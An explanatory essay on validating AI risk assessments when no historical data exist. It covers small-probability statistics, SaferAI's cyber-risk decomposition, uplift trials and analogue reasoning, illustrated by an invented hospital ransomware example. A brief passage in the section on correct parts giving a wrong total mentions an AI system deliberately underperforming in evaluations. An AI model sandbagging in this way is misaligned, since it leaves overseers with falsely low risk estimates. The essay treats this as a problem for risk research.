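# Validating AI risk assessments without historical data

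## Why there is too little data to test an AI risk estimate

An AI risk assessment is a document or model that sets out which harms an AI system could cause, and how likely and how severe each would be. Rules for companies that build the most advanced systems increasingly call for one. Examples include the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the commitments that companies signed at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. These mostly do not specify a method, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

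People normally check a forecast by waiting to see what happens. An insurer can also compare a flood damage model with decades of flood records. The worst harms in an AI assessment have not happened, so there are no such records to check it against. Older industries offer limited help. Several of them routinely calculate accident probabilities, but Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017) note in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* that there is much less academic research on whether such calculations are valid.

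### What an assessment claims

In an invented example, a developer is about to release a language model, and its assessors worry about ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. They write down a *scenario*, a sequence of steps that leads from a hazard to a harm. In this scenario, a criminal gang of modest skill gets help from the model, breaks into a hospital's network, spreads through it unnoticed, encrypts the patient records and demands money. The assessors estimate that without the model, such gangs would make 200 attempts a year and 5% would succeed. That is 10 successful attacks, which at $4 million each would cost $40 million a year. With the model, they expect 300 attempts and a success rate of 8%, or 24 successful attacks costing $96 million a year.

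The rise from 5% to 8% is *uplift*, the increase in a person's ability or success that comes from using an AI system. The $96 million is the *overall estimate*, the figure given to whoever decides on the release. The assessors also describe a much rarer and worse scenario, in which an attack spreads through a shared software supplier and closes hospitals across a country. They estimate the chance of this at one in a thousand each year.

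Real assessments can have the same structure. Jackson and colleagues describe a method in which analysts estimate how often attacks begin, how likely each one is to be completed and how much damage follows. They make these estimates first from historical data, then again with the AI system's contribution added.

The *validity* of an assessment is how closely it matches what happens in the world. If it predicts 24 attacks a year and gangs carry out 60, its validity is poor. *Reliability* is how closely separate assessments of the same system agree with one another. Two teams that both estimate $96 million agree perfectly, but both may be wrong. (Engineers also use "reliability" for how rarely a machine fails; "failure rate" avoids the confusion.) *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match the frequencies later observed. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated assessor gives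 an 8% probability, about 8% happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, because a single 8% event is consistent with the forecast whether it happens or not. A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in a defined class of cases, such as ransomware attacks per hospital per year. For a new kind of harm, people may disagree even about which class to use.

### How many event-free uses are enough

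If each use of a system has the same unknown probability p of causing the harm, independently of every other use, the chance of n uses in a row without harm is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) for small p. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than one use in a million, a tester needs about three million uses without the harm.

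Three million uses are enough only if there are no occurrences. A single occurrence raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs 4.7 million uses. A system can also fail the test while meeting the standard. If its true rate is one in two million, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing three million uses without an occurrence.

A student asking a popular chatbot for help with an essay doesn't test whether a gang can close a country's hospitals, so such conversations don't count toward the three million trials. The relevant trials are the 300 attacks a year, and 300 attacks without a national shutdown would show only that fewer than 1% of attacks cause one. The assessors' figure of one in a thousand per year equals one in 300,000 per attack. Supporting it by counting would take 900,000 attacks, or 3,000 years' worth. Their other figures are far easier to check,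 because a year or two of complete records could be enough to distinguish a success rate of 8% from one of 5%.

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten.

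Butler and Finelli also tried shortcuts, such as fixing bugs as they turn up and extrapolating the falling failure rate. They fitted a curve to a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that curve, a team would have to fix 23 bugs before the program was good enough, and finding the twenty-third alone would take 340,000 years.

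Separate teams might write three versions of a program and have the versions vote, so that the system fails only when at least two fail together. If the versions fail independently, joint failures are very rare because the individual probabilities multiply. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, however, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Even a dependence that matters can be too small to detect in testing. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies about one joint failure in ten billion hours. If the true rate were one in ten million, a hundred years of testing would most likely still show none.

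Jackson and colleagues report that most AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it on evidence. If the observer starts in complete ignorance and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of a further t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so a thousand hours without failure give an even chance of another thousand. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires first observing a billion such hours. An observer who tests for a thousand hours and then claims a million must, in effect, have believed that claim before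 the test began.

Computers have since become much faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that very long simulated tests had become feasible. The doubt is then whether the test set-up is trustworthy and whether the program that marks the answers does so correctly. Something similar seems true of language models. A developer can run millions of automated prompts through a model and still not know whether they resemble anything a determined gang would try.

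The best-known public version of this calculation concerns driverless cars, though it is now partly out of date. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, concluded that such cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) repeated their central figure on a system safety mailing list. Cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. In 2016, Fortune reported that the most any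 developer had logged was about 1.3 million miles.

Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, and the company puts their rate of crashes with serious injury or worse at 95% below that of human drivers. More common events took less driving to judge. An independent study covered by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) counted 1.28 crashes per million miles over some 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is roughly 64 crashes where human drivers would have had 203. The evidence covers only the conditions in which the cars drive, which Quartz (2026) notes are urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo also got this data only after putting the cars on the road, which is tolerable when a bad outcome is one crash and the company can take the fleet off the road.

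### What longer testing cannot fix

A count of event-free uses applies to only one version of a system, and AI developers keep replacing their models. Littlewood and Strigini described this problem for ordinary bug fixes, which change much less than a new AI model does. A fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. The only way they could see to gain confidence in the repaired program was to run it for a long time again.

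Earlier versions of a model provide only weak evidence that the next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knows nothing else, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight models released without disaster, the ninth would still have a 10% chance of causing one. Even this estimate assumes that the ninth model resembles the first eight, and developers usually build a new model to do things its predecessors could not.

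People also react to assessments. Suppose the hospital assessors publish their $96 million estimate. The developer then makes the model refuse more requests, hospitals buy better backups, and the year ends with $30 million of damage. The estimate is about three times the actual damage, but it may have been right if nobody had reacted. To allow for such reactions, assessors can attach conditions to the estimate (this model, these safeguards, these defences), but then the year's damage tests the estimate only if the conditions held, which they seldom will. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models are snapshots of an attack on an assumed defence, while real attackers and defenders adjust to one another within a single attack and from month to month.

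Waiting for catastrophes to test the model would defeat its purpose, because, as Jackson and colleagues observe, the outcomes that would validate it are the ones it exists to help people avoid. They add that no one has documented near misses well enough to use them as a substitute.

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of this kind, which can be asked of science but which science cannot answer. To find out by direct experiment whether a radiation dose of 150 millirem raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, one would need about eight billion mice. To measure the rate of a very improbable reactor accident, one might have to run a thousand reactors for ten thousand years. Both are questions of fact, and only the size of the experiment prevents an answer. Weinberg thought that scientists had a duty to make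 clear where the science ends, because beyond that point the decision is political.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Where counting cannot supply a probability, analysts have to argue for one from theory, models and expert judgement. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a figure reached in this way holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". The probability that a decision-maker needs is then

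P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. An analyst's report supplies P(X|A) and nothing else.

Suppose the report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader puts the chance of a hidden flaw at one in a thousand, and the risk of catastrophe if there is a flaw also at one in a thousand. The first term of the formula is 0.999 × one in a billion, and the second is one in a thousand × one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. If the analysts had lowered their estimate to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

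One in a thousand is probably too small an allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. None of these figures comes from risk assessments, for which Ord and colleagues say there are no reliable statistics on calculation errors. But Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, takes it as a fact that costly analyses in support of very low accident probabilities are often wrong.

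To make P(A) easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues split it into three questions about whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculation is correct. An analyst who is 99% sure of each is about 97% sure that the whole argument is sound. For the hospital assessors, the theory might be that gangs attack where they expect to make the most money, and the model is their list of attack steps. Even a simple mistake can make the calculation wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

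When a stated risk is close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it raises the total, because almost any other value is higher; doubt likewise lowers an estimate that is close to certain. For a middling probability, an unknown flaw might just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated. This is also why the correction matters so little to everyday estimates, such as Ord and colleagues' example of a 10% risk that becomes 10.001%. It can matter a lot for the one-in-a-thousand hospital shutdown. If the assessors' argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the shutdown has a 5% yearly probability in that case, the total is 0.59%, about six times the original figure.

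Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, even though it may also be flawed, because both would have to fail. Two risk analyses that rest on the same assumptions about attackers are not independent and can go wrong together, much as the 27 programs did.

### Should such numbers guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They see three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic. The first is to generalise from past cases, but none are similar enough. The second is to deduce the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the large ones that nobody has seen, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and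 how governments respond to it. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records. The 75th percentile among the experts was 12%, while the 25th percentile among the forecasters was too close to zero to read off the chart.

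A good track record does not show that a forecaster is right about small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. A 95% chance of telling them apart by their scores would require on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Someone who inflates every tiny risk can therefore keep an excellent score for a lifetime. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many forecasters do inflate such risks, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting about it. They also argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and that a hunch is not enough.

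Their argument also applies to the error formula. They say that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so anyone who assigns a value to P(not A) is guessing. Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values are out of reach, but reply that crude ones are enough to change how a calculation looks. Both points seem right. The formula works very well for discrediting a claimed probability of one in a billion, but much less well for finding a better estimate.

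The main reply is that people have to make decisions before better numbers are available. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. It argues that people have to work with rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) defended probabilities on other grounds. They count it as a benefit of the method if a careful calculation shows that there is little reason for confidence in a system before its release.

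Jackson and colleagues, who build risk models themselves, have the modest goal of giving decision-makers enough information to choose reasonably under uncertainty. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but still rank two safeguards in the same order of effectiveness, and that ranking may be all that matters to someone with a limited budget. The standard is sensible, but someone still has to test whether the estimates improve decisions.

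The two sides mostly discuss different estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using extinction probabilities to justify public policy, especially burdensome restrictions. They do not object to private use of such forecasts, and they welcome forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. Jackson and colleagues deal with misuse in cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, plus some cases of losing control of an AI system. The $96 million estimate for hospital ransomware is clearly within that scope, and because ransomware attacks have happened before, most of the case against extinction forecasts does not apply to it.

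The two positions conflict over thresholds. Some modellers want a risk estimate above a set threshold to trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. Jackson and colleagues accept that this requires conservative upper bounds and stronger evidence than ranking safeguards does, but many current models may give only lower bounds because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. A shutdown of a country's hospitals would be far less severe than extinction, but no historical record supports the one-in-a-thousand estimate, and a regulator who blocked a release because of it would owe the developer much the same explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

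## Splitting the assessment into claims that can be tested

If hospital ransomware causes $30 million of damage by the end of the year instead of the predicted $96 million, the total alone doesn't show which of the assessors' beliefs was wrong. They may have overestimated how many gangs would attack, how much the model would help, or what an attack costs. Two errors can also cancel out, making the total right by luck. The assessors will learn more, and sooner, if they write down each belief as a separate claim and ask what evidence would refute it.

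The success rate needs splitting further, into the chance of completing each step. Suppose that without the model, a gang has a 20% chance of breaking into a hospital's network, then a 50% chance of spreading through it unnoticed, then a 50% chance of encrypting the records. Multiplying these gives the 5% in the original estimate. The assessors expect the model to help only with the break-in, raising that chance to 32% and the overall success rate to 8% (0.32 × 0.5 × 0.5).

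The $96 million estimate is also based on every gang getting the model's full help. If only a quarter of gangs can get past its safeguards and the rest carry on as before, the expected damage is a quarter of $96 million plus three quarters of $40 million, or $54 million.

| Claim | Hospital example | Evidence that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of scenarios is complete | Ransomware at one hospital; an attack through a shared supplier | A serious attack that fits neither scenario |
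| Number of attempts | 200 a year, rising to 300 | Counts of attacks, including failed ones |
| Success at each step | 20%, 50% and 50% without the model | Records of the step at which attacks failed |
| Uplift | Break-ins succeed 32% of the time instead of 20% | A trial in which some people have the model and others do not |
| Safeguards | A quarter of gangs get past them | Attempts by skilled testers to get past them |
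| Size of the harm | $4 million per successful attack | Insurance claims and hospitals' recovery costs |
| How the parts combine | Multiplying them gives the total | Success rates for whole attacks |

Some of this evidence is hard to get. Attackers publish little, mostly about their successes, and victims can report only the attacks they notice. The "without the model" figures will also become harder to check. Jackson and colleagues expect data on unaided attacks to dry up as criminals build AI into their work. Experiments with recruited participants may then be the only way to measure uplift.

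### SaferAI's six steps

The research organisation SaferAI has published a six-step procedure for splitting up an estimate in this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies them to cyberattacks.

The modellers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. There are about 560 possible combinations. The modellers discard the unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and favour attacks that are already common or that AI seems likely to help. This leaves nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

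For each scenario they then estimate four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They split the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that lists 14 "tactics", such as gaining access and moving through a network. They include a tactic in the model only if failing at it would stop the attack.

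The third step is to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. These estimates come from police forces, government agencies, security companies and past cases. An outside expert reviews each model, and one reviewer caught all three estimates that SaferAI had deliberately falsified as a test. The remaining steps are to choose measurements of AI ability, estimate how that ability changes each factor, and combine the results.

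SaferAI left out the effect of safeguards, reasoning that determined attackers can currently get around most of them. Its figures therefore apply to attackers with unrestricted use of an AI system. A developer estimating the risk from its own product has to add a claim about the effect of its safeguards and test that claim separately.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

SaferAI measured AI ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. It considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The modellers ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and picked five, ranging from easy to hard.

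Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated the chance that a criminal group with full use of an AI system would complete a given step of the attack, if a specified task were the hardest the system could reliably solve. "Reliably" meant more than nine times out of ten. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, each expert made 50 such estimates in each of two rounds, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability.

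For the hospital break-in, the experts might estimate a probability of 20% without AI, 32% with a system that solves the third task, and 45% with one that solves the fifth. When a new model comes out, assessors can run the benchmark and look up the matching probability without consulting the experts again.

The weakest part of the method is the step from a benchmark score to a change in any of the factors. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link the two, so this step relies entirely on judgement. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, though several of the attacks depend on it.

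SaferAI combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. It first turns each expert's ranges into probability curves. Then it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get a yearly damage figure. After many repetitions, the spread of the figures shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly damage, but not how much damage varies by chance from year to year. Using one expert for each draw preserves any tendency of that expert to be pessimistic or optimistic throughout.

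Simply multiplying the best guesses would be quicker, but people tend to give the most likely value as their best guess, and this can differ a lot from the average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a curve whose average is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose the hospital assessors think that 300 attacks are most likely but that the number could be anywhere from 150 to 900. The average is then 375, and the expected damage rises from $96 million to $120 million, although nobody has changed a best guess.

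Estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The nine experts had covered only ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model to simulate five experts. The model's written explanation for the two decreases was that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the no-AI estimates, which by itself lowered the averages and so produced part of the apparent drop in risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

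### How correct parts can give a wrong total

Suppose an attack has seven steps and tests show that gangs succeed at each one half the time. The chance of completing all seven is 0.8% (0.5⁷) if the steps are independent, but 50% if a single factor makes them all succeed or fail together. Tests of single steps can't distinguish between these two cases.

Most real cases will lie between these two. If half the gangs are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time, the average for every step is still 50%. A skilled gang completes all seven steps 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the time, and an unskilled one almost never does, so the overall figure is about 24%. An assessor who multiplied the seven correct averages would get 0.5⁷, or 0.8%, which is too low by a factor of about thirty.

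Dependence can also lower the total. A noisy break-in may alert the hospital's security staff and make every later step harder. Shared causes lower the total instead of raising it when an attacker has two alternative ways in. If a fake email and a software flaw each work at 20% of hospitals, independently, an attacker who tries both gets into 36%. If they work at the same badly defended hospitals, the attacker still gets into only 20%.

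The remedy for a chain of steps is to ask a different question. The probability that all the steps succeed is always

P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

where each term is the chance of a step given that the attacker has already completed the ones before it. Among the mixed gangs, half complete the first step, but those who do are mostly skilled, so 82% of them complete the second and 89% of the remainder complete the third. Multiplying these conditional rates gives the correct 24%. Murray and colleagues do ask experts to assume that the previous step has succeeded. Whether experts really adjust their answers is another matter, and an evaluator who tests each step on fresh volunteers will measure the unconditional 50%.

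Conditional questions about steps do not account for dependence between the larger factors. More gangs will presumably attack hospitals if attacks succeed more often, but SaferAI's models leave this connection out. Suppose the hospital assessors consider two futures equally likely, one with 200 attempts and a 5% success rate and the other with 400 attempts and an 11% success rate. The averages are still 300 attempts and 8%, but the expected number of successful attacks is 27, not the 24 obtained by multiplying the averages.

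A single mistake in testing could matter much more. If evaluators fail to draw out what an AI system can do, or the system deliberately underperforms, every factor that depends on the system's score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if a risk model included the probability of such a failure, that probability would matter more than any other parameter.

Most AI risk models assume their parameters are independent anyway, partly because modeling the relationships between them takes so much work. Five parameters have ten pairs that might be related, and ten parameters have 45. Experts would have to estimate those relationships too, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra uncertainty could cancel out the benefit of including them.

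Small errors can compound even without dependence. For small-company ransomware, SaferAI compared a language model's estimates with those of nine experts. The probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and dollars were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In SaferAI's comparison, the model's and experts' estimates of how much AI raises total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

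A correct estimate of average damage can look wrong when checked against a short record of attacks. Suppose 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million and the hundredth costs $301 million. The average is $4 million, as the assessors claimed, but a record of 50 attacks has a 60% chance of including none of the $301 million attacks. The average in that record would be $1 million, and the assessors would wrongly cut their estimate by three quarters. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme losses separately, because experts find it hard to account for them when estimating an average by intuition.

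### Checking a model against itself

A sensitivity analysis can reveal some weaknesses without any outside data. The analyst changes one input at a time and sees how much the total changes. When the total is a product, doubling any factor doubles it, so the factors with the widest plausible range matter most. If the cost of a hospital attack could be from $2 million to $8 million, the total runs from $48 million to $192 million. If the break-in rate with the model is between 28% and 36%, the total only runs from $84 million to $108 million. The assessors should therefore collect insurance claims to narrow the cost range before they pay for more tests of the model. In SaferAI's models, no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty, so the analysis gives less guidance about which input to investigate first.

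A reviewer can also check whether the ranking of factors stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. SaferAI ranks the factors with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. When the factors are multiplied together, each one's share of the increase is proportional to the logarithm of its growth. In the hospital example, attempts grow by a factor of 1.5 and the success rate by 1.6, while the damage per attack does not change. Attempts therefore account for 46% of the increase and the success rate for 54%.

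Suppose a second panel expects 500 attempts and a 6% success rate. Its total is $120 million, fairly close to the first panel's $96 million, but attempts now account for 83% of the increase. The first panel's figures suggest spending on stronger network defences, while the second's suggest spending on deterring gangs from attacking. Two panels can therefore roughly agree on the total but disagree in ways that matter for choosing a safeguard.

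A risk model should also respond sensibly to changes in its inputs. If an AI system can solve harder tasks in addition to all the easier ones, the estimated risk should not fall. The totals from SaferAI's human experts passed this test, but those from the language model sometimes failed it, perhaps because the language model gave too much weight to whether the particular task resembled the attack.

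The most demanding of these checks is to build a second model with a different structure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of causes that can include defenders' security measures, which SaferAI holds fixed. Running both models on the hospital scenario would show how much of the $96 million depends on the assumption that hospitals don't change their security measures. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* splits risk into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. It identifies one main bottleneck, the development of exceptionally powerful exploits that let a program spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. This model covers a different kind of attack from SaferAI's nine, so their totals cannot be compared directly.

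Weather forecasters average several models, giving more weight to those with better track records. AI risk models have no track records, so assessors would also have to set the weights by judgement.

All these checks test whether a model is coherent, but a coherent model can be false. If every version of the model assumes that gangs want money, their results may agree and still leave out a group that wants to cause chaos.

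### Testing uplift in randomised trials

Uplift is the claim best suited to an experiment. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare how many in each group complete a task. Because assignment is random, a large enough gap between the groups is unlikely to come from differences in skill.

Splitting the estimate allows such a trial to be much smaller. Researchers would need about 1,060 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8% in the success rate of whole attacks, at the usual 5% significance level. If the assessors are right that the model helps only with the break-in, researchers could test that step alone. They would then need to detect a rise from 20% to 32%, which takes about 210 attempts in each group.

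*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial of whether language models help novices with complex tasks in a physical laboratory. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completion of a sequence of tasks modelled on reverse genetics, a technique for producing a virus from a copy of its genetic material. The trial found no improvement in completion from access to language models, but so few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed a modest effect. If 5% finish without help, for instance, a trial with 100 people per group has about a one in four chance of detecting a doubling to 10%.

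The results for the separate steps were more informative. People with language models were more likely to start tasks and got further through the procedures, even though no more of them finished in the time available. These analyses were exploratory, so they support running a new trial more than drawing a firm conclusion. Still, they suggest that a risk model should not assume that no effect on completion means no effect on any step.

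The trial also casts doubt on using benchmarks to predict what novices can do. Experts write the questions in tests such as LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test in technical language, and a model that answers them well may still not help a beginner at a laboratory bench. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Watching someone keep a culture sterile, or judge by eye whether cells are healthy, may teach more than reading about it. However, participants might have done better with more training in using the models, so the benchmarks may overstate what untrained novices can do but still be accurate for trained ones.

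*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers biology work done on a computer. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Many of the questions came from benchmarks that developers also run on the models. This design can test whether novices get good answers from a model, but whether they can then do the laboratory work is a separate claim. Because the answers to the questions came from only ten people, they are also weaker evidence about novices in general than their number might suggest.

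In cybersecurity, developers and outside evaluators run similar studies, giving novice hackers unrestricted access to an AI model and a challenge to complete. Jackson and colleagues propose using these studies for partial validation, which means testing one component of a risk model when nobody can test the whole. Assessors have to make their prediction before they use the trial's result. If the hospital assessors predict a 32% break-in rate and a trial finds 22%, they learn that their estimate was too high. If they put the trial's 22% into the risk model first, the two figures will match automatically, so comparing them won't test the estimate.

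Like a count of event-free uses, a trial covers only one version of an AI system. Some trials are impossible because no one can randomly assign elite state hackers to spy on real targets with and without AI. A trial also does not show how many criminals will make an attempt, or how much damage they will do.

### Detailed models or a direct estimate

Critics of SaferAI's approach doubt that splitting the assessment improves the estimate of total damage. They would describe a new AI system to experts as fully as possible and ask them directly how much damage it will cause in a year. Experts who think about the whole problem can allow for more gangs launching attacks when attacks are profitable, hospitals spending more on defence as losses mount, and governments intervening if the damage becomes severe. Any of these could change the total more than an error in the break-in rate would, but a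 chain of multiplied probabilities leaves them out unless someone thinks to add them.

The critics also distrust the agreement that narrow questions produce. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. The modeller has then settled that question with a formula, so the result leaves out the experts' uncertainty about it.

SaferAI's researchers reply that experts often disagree about a total because they are picturing different attacks. When the questions are narrow, everyone considers the same attack, so the remaining disagreement is about the facts. Experts have told the researchers that narrow questions are easier to answer. Some studies from the 1980s and 1990s also found that people estimated a quantity better after splitting it into parts, though those findings may not apply to AI risk. The researchers admit that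 the gain may be lost when they multiply the answers. They also point out that a hospital cannot use a single total to choose which defence to buy.

Murray and colleagues' written method allows for some of the criticism. They note that splitting a step forces the modeller to list specific ways of doing it, and the list will miss some that an expert would have considered without spelling them out. Experts may also imagine different methods for different parts, so the combined figure may not describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting where there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how attackers manage it. At the workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues, participants were sceptical that the available data justify very detailed models, and saw a risk of false precision.

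The critics are probably right that missing considerations are a bigger danger than badly estimated steps, but an expert who gives only a total, such as $300 million, gives the hospital assessors nothing to test until the year is over. The assessors can get some of the benefit of both approaches by asking the same experts for a total before showing them the $96 million that comes from multiplying the parts. They can then ask the experts to explain the gap, though the gap itself doesn't show which figure is better. If the experts say that a few large ransoms would triple the number of attempts, they have made a new claim that counts of attacks after past large ransoms could refute.

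## Choosing analogues and testing whether they transfer

The hospital assessors expect their model to raise the number of attacks from 200 a year to 300, and no trial can test that figure. Before the release, the best evidence may be what happened when earlier tools made hacking easier. Each of those tools is an *analogue*, a technology or class of events whose record assessors use in place of the one they lack.

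### Borrowing evidence step by step

Toxicologists have detailed rules for drawing conclusions from analogues. In *read-across*, they predict how an untested chemical will affect the body from tests of similar chemicals. *Guidance on the use of read‐across for chemical safety assessment* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Food Safety Authority, sets out seven steps, from stating the problem to reporting the conclusion. *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* (Hartung and Rovida, 2025) notes that the first step includes deciding how much uncertainty is acceptable. An assessor who makes that decision after seeing the result can choose a limit that the result meets.

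Much the same procedure works for AI. Assessors begin by naming the claim that lacks data. "Cyber risk from AI" is too vague to have an analogue, but "attempted cyberattacks on hospitals will rise by half in the year after the model's release" is specific enough. They then list candidate analogues before looking at any figures, so that they aren't tempted to keep only the convenient ones. For the hospital claim, the list might include three hacking kits that criminals could rent, a spy agency's leaked hacking tools, and an earlier chatbot.

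Next, the assessors compare causes. They expect more attempts because the model lowers the skill needed to break in. The rented kits did that too, although they contained no AI. The earlier chatbot is far more like the new model, but if it was no help with hacking, the number of attacks after its release is irrelevant. The leaked tools helped only gangs that were already skilled, so the assessors drop them as well. Bennekou and colleagues similarly advise toxicologists to look for evidence that two molecules act on the body in the same way, in addition to using a computer to score how alike their structures are.

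The assessors then adjust for known differences. Suppose attacks on hospitals rose by 44%, 80% and 200% in the years after the three kits appeared, when such attacks were already growing by 20% a year. Dividing out the background growth leaves rises of 20%, 50% and 150%. Applying these to 200 attempts gives 240, 300 and 500 attempts. With an 8% success rate and $4 million of damage per successful attack, the yearly total is $77 million, $96 million or $160 million. The assessors should report all three, because the middle figure alone would hide most of the uncertainty.

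Bennekou and colleagues call for a stronger case for using read-across to show that a chemical is harmless than to show that it is hazardous, because a false alarm at least leads to a cautious decision. It seems reasonable to treat AI the same way and scrutinize an analogue more closely when a developer offers it as proof of safety than when it prompts further testing.

### One event, many base rates

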